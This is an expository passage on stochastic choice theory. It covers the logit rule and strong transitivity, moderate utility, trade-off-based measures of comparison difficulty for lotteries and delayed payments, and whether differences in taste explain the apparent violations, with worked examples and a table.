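Under the logit rule, the difficulty of a comparison depends only on the difference in value between the options, so the rule requires strong transitivity. If someone chooses i over j 60% of the time and j over k 80% of the time, the odds of choosing i over k must be 1.5 × 4 = 6, which means choosing i 85.7% of the time.

Leonard Savage gave an example in which the logit rule seems wrong. A child can't decide between a bicycle and a pony, and still can't when the shop owner brings out the same bicycle with a bell. But between the two bicycles, the child immediately picks the one with the bell. Under the logit rule, a child who is equally likely to choose the plain bicycle or the pony, and almost certain to choose the bicycle with the bell over the plain one, must also be almost certain to choose it over the pony.

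He and Natenzon, in *Moderate Utility*, study a more flexible rule:

P(i over j) = F([u(i) − u(j)] / d(i, j)),

where F is increasing and d is a distance that measures how different the options are. With a logistic F, the precision for a pair is proportional to 1/d(i, j). The ordinary logit rule is the case where d is the same for every pair. He and Natenzon prove that choices between pairs from a finite set fit this formula exactly when they satisfy moderate transitivity. In the 60% and 80% example, the person must choose i over k more than 60% of the time, but not necessarily more than 80%.

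They illustrate the need for this with an experiment by Soltani, De Martino and Camerer on 21 Caltech students. The experimenters adjusted a high-risk and a low-risk lottery until each student chose them about equally often. When a third lottery was plainly better than the low-risk one, students chose it over the low-risk lottery 95% of the time, but over the high-risk lottery only 78% of the time. When the third lottery was plainly worse than the low-risk one, students chose the low-risk lottery over it 96% of the time, but chose the high-risk lottery over it only 67% of the time.

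The low-risk and high-risk lotteries have the same utility in a logit model, because the students chose them equally often. The differences in value are therefore the same in both comparisons, so only λ can explain why the log-odds fall from 2.94 to 1.27 for the better lottery and from 3.18 to 0.71 for the worse one. To fit these figures, λ would have to be 2.3 times as high in the easy comparison as in the hard one for the better lottery, and 4.5 times as high for the worse one. That is a large range for λ when the lotteries differ only in their prizes and probabilities.

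### Measuring the size of a trade-off

Moderate utility allows almost any distance, so it can't predict in advance which comparisons will be difficult. Shubatt and Yang (2024), in *Tradeoffs and Comparison Complexity*, propose a formula for each domain. For lotteries, they arrange the outcomes of each from worst to best and average the absolute gap in utility between them:

d(x, y) = ∫ |u(x at quantile q) − u(y at quantile q)| dq, for q from 0 to 1.

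For example, take a lottery that pays $27 with probability 25% and otherwise $3, against one that pays $20 with probability 20% and otherwise $3.20. With linear utility, the gap is 20 cents over the lowest 75% of outcomes, $23.80 over the next 5% and $7 over the top 20%, which averages $2.74. For payment streams, the distance is the discounted gap between the total amounts that the two streams have paid out by each date:

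d(x, y) = ln(1/δ) × ∫ |total paid by x up to t − total paid by y up to t| × δ^t dt.

The ease of a comparison depends on r, the difference in value divided by this distance. It reaches its maximum of 1 when there is no trade-off. In the version that Shubatt and Yang prefer, the probability of choosing the better option is

(1 − κ) − (0.5 − κ) × (1 − r)^γ,

where κ is the error rate without a trade-off and γ governs how quickly errors fall as r rises. The table applies this to their own examples, with linear utility, κ = 0.02, γ = 1 and a discount factor of 0.835 per year.

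| Better option | Worse option | Difference in value | Distance | Better option chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% chance of $27, otherwise $3 | 20% chance of $20, otherwise $3.20 | $2.44 | $2.74 | 92.7% |
| Sure $9 | 20% chance of $20, otherwise $3.20 | $2.44 | $6.84 | 67.1% |
| $60 in 61 days | $40 in 60 days | $19.39 | $19.43 | 97.9% |
| $100 in 3 years | $40 in 60 days | $19.39 | $50.48 | 68.4% |

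Under an ordinary logit rule, the first two rows have equal probabilities, and so do the last two. To match the table, λ would have to be about 3.6 times as high in the first row as in the second.

Shubatt and Yang tested the formulas on large sets of choices between lotteries, between delayed payments, and between goods with several features. When problems were repeated, people were 15 percentage points more likely to reverse their choice on those with the largest trade-offs than on those with the smallest. They also took longer on problems with larger trade-offs and felt less sure of their choices. Adding this kind of noise to leading models of lottery and intertemporal choice improved their predictions by 10% to 22%. The new model captured over 90% of the predictable variation in both kinds of choice.

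Their model also fixes the problem that a λ realistic for lotteries implies people will choose $10 over $11 far too often. This choice involves no trade-off, so r is 1 and people take the $11 with probability 1 − κ. But, as with Wilcox's contextual utility, that probability is the same however much the two sure sums differ. κ must also be the same for lotteries and delayed payments, because sure, immediate sums belong to both domains.

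Delaying both payments equally also leaves the choice probabilities unchanged, because it multiplies the difference in value and the distance by the same discount factor, which cancels. The model therefore satisfies weak stationarity even with geometric discounting. For the same reason, dividing both winning probabilities by four doesn't change the choice probabilities if losing pays nothing. Shubatt and Yang acknowledge that their basic version can't explain the Allais paradox or violations of stationarity in direct choices, though they offer extensions with other preferences.

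The drawback is that this rule violates neutrality when people make decisions separately. Suppose κ is 0.02 and a person decides independently whether to take $1, another $1 and $2. They take only the two $1 payments 1.9% of the time and only the $2 payment 0.04% of the time. Both results pay $2, so the difference violates neutrality. Any rule with a fixed error rate between 0 and 50% for every pair of unequal sums has the same problem.

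Difficult trade-offs may also distort the discount functions and risk attitudes that analysts put into their models. Shubatt and Yang found that people appeared to discount hyperbolically when they stated an immediate sum equal in value to a delayed payment, but the pattern reversed when they stated a delay instead. People also seemed to overweight small probabilities in one format and underweight them in another. In Shubatt and Yang's model, both patterns arise because people who find a comparison hard give answers near the middle of the list of possible answers.

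### Difficulty, or differences in taste

Pooled data can make comparisons look difficult when they are not. *Is Complexity the Problem?* (Si, 2026) gives an example from a snack experiment. Participants chose KitKat over M&M's 84% of the time, M&M's over fruit snacks 58% of the time, and KitKat over fruit snacks only 61% of the time. Strong transitivity requires the last figure to be above 84%.

These percentages could arise because chocolate and fruit are hard to compare. They would also arise if nobody ever made a mistake and 58% of people ranked KitKat first and fruit last, 23% ranked fruit first and M&M's last, 16% ranked fruit first and KitKat last, and 3% ranked KitKat first and M&M's last. Each person could then follow a logit rule with a very high λ, and the apparent variation in difficulty would come entirely from averaging across people.

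Si developed a statistical test that allows for differences between people without assuming a particular utility function. In the snack data and a second data set, on how similar images look, these differences explained the violations better than varying difficulty did. A model that allowed for them accounted for more of the real data while ruling out more of the patterns that random data could produce. Neither data set involves lotteries or delayed money, so the results are more a warning about method than evidence against Shubatt and Yang.

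Variation in taste could also explain students' choices between the Caltech lotteries, even though the experimenters adjusted the lotteries for each student. Suppose a student's risk aversion varies from choice to choice and favours the low-risk lottery half the time. The improved version of that lottery then beats the high-risk one in all of those cases and some of the others, which could easily add up to 78%. A tremble would account for the few times students rejected the plainly better lottery. The random parameter models in earlier sections work this way, without assuming that any comparison is difficult.

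Some choice patterns can distinguish between the explanations. Suppose people choose A over B and B over C 90% of the time each, but A over C only 60% of the time. A mixture of people with fixed rankings cannot produce this pattern, because at least 80% of them would have to rank A above C. Si shows that such a mixture still cannot produce it if each person also makes random errors that depend only on differences in utility. A single person could produce it if some comparisons are harder than others.

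The reversed choices in Shubatt and Yang's repeated questions are harder to explain by fixed differences between people, since someone with a fixed ranking would choose the same option each time. Tastes that vary within a person could still explain the results for lotteries and delays, because a change in risk aversion or patience matters only when there is a trade-off. The choices between goods with several features are stronger evidence against explanations based on taste. The experimenters set the value of each feature, so one option was objectively better and taste should not have mattered, but errors still rose with the size of the trade-off.

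A low error rate does not necessarily mean that people are making good decisions. Chambers, Masatlioglu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Measuring Choice Difficulty* that the randomness of choices, people's confidence and the expected payoff from choosing need not rank two situations in the same way. For example, someone who knows only which of two options is better on average will choose the same one every time. A logit rule fitted to those choices would have a very high estimated λ, even though the person never notices the cases where the other option is worth far more.
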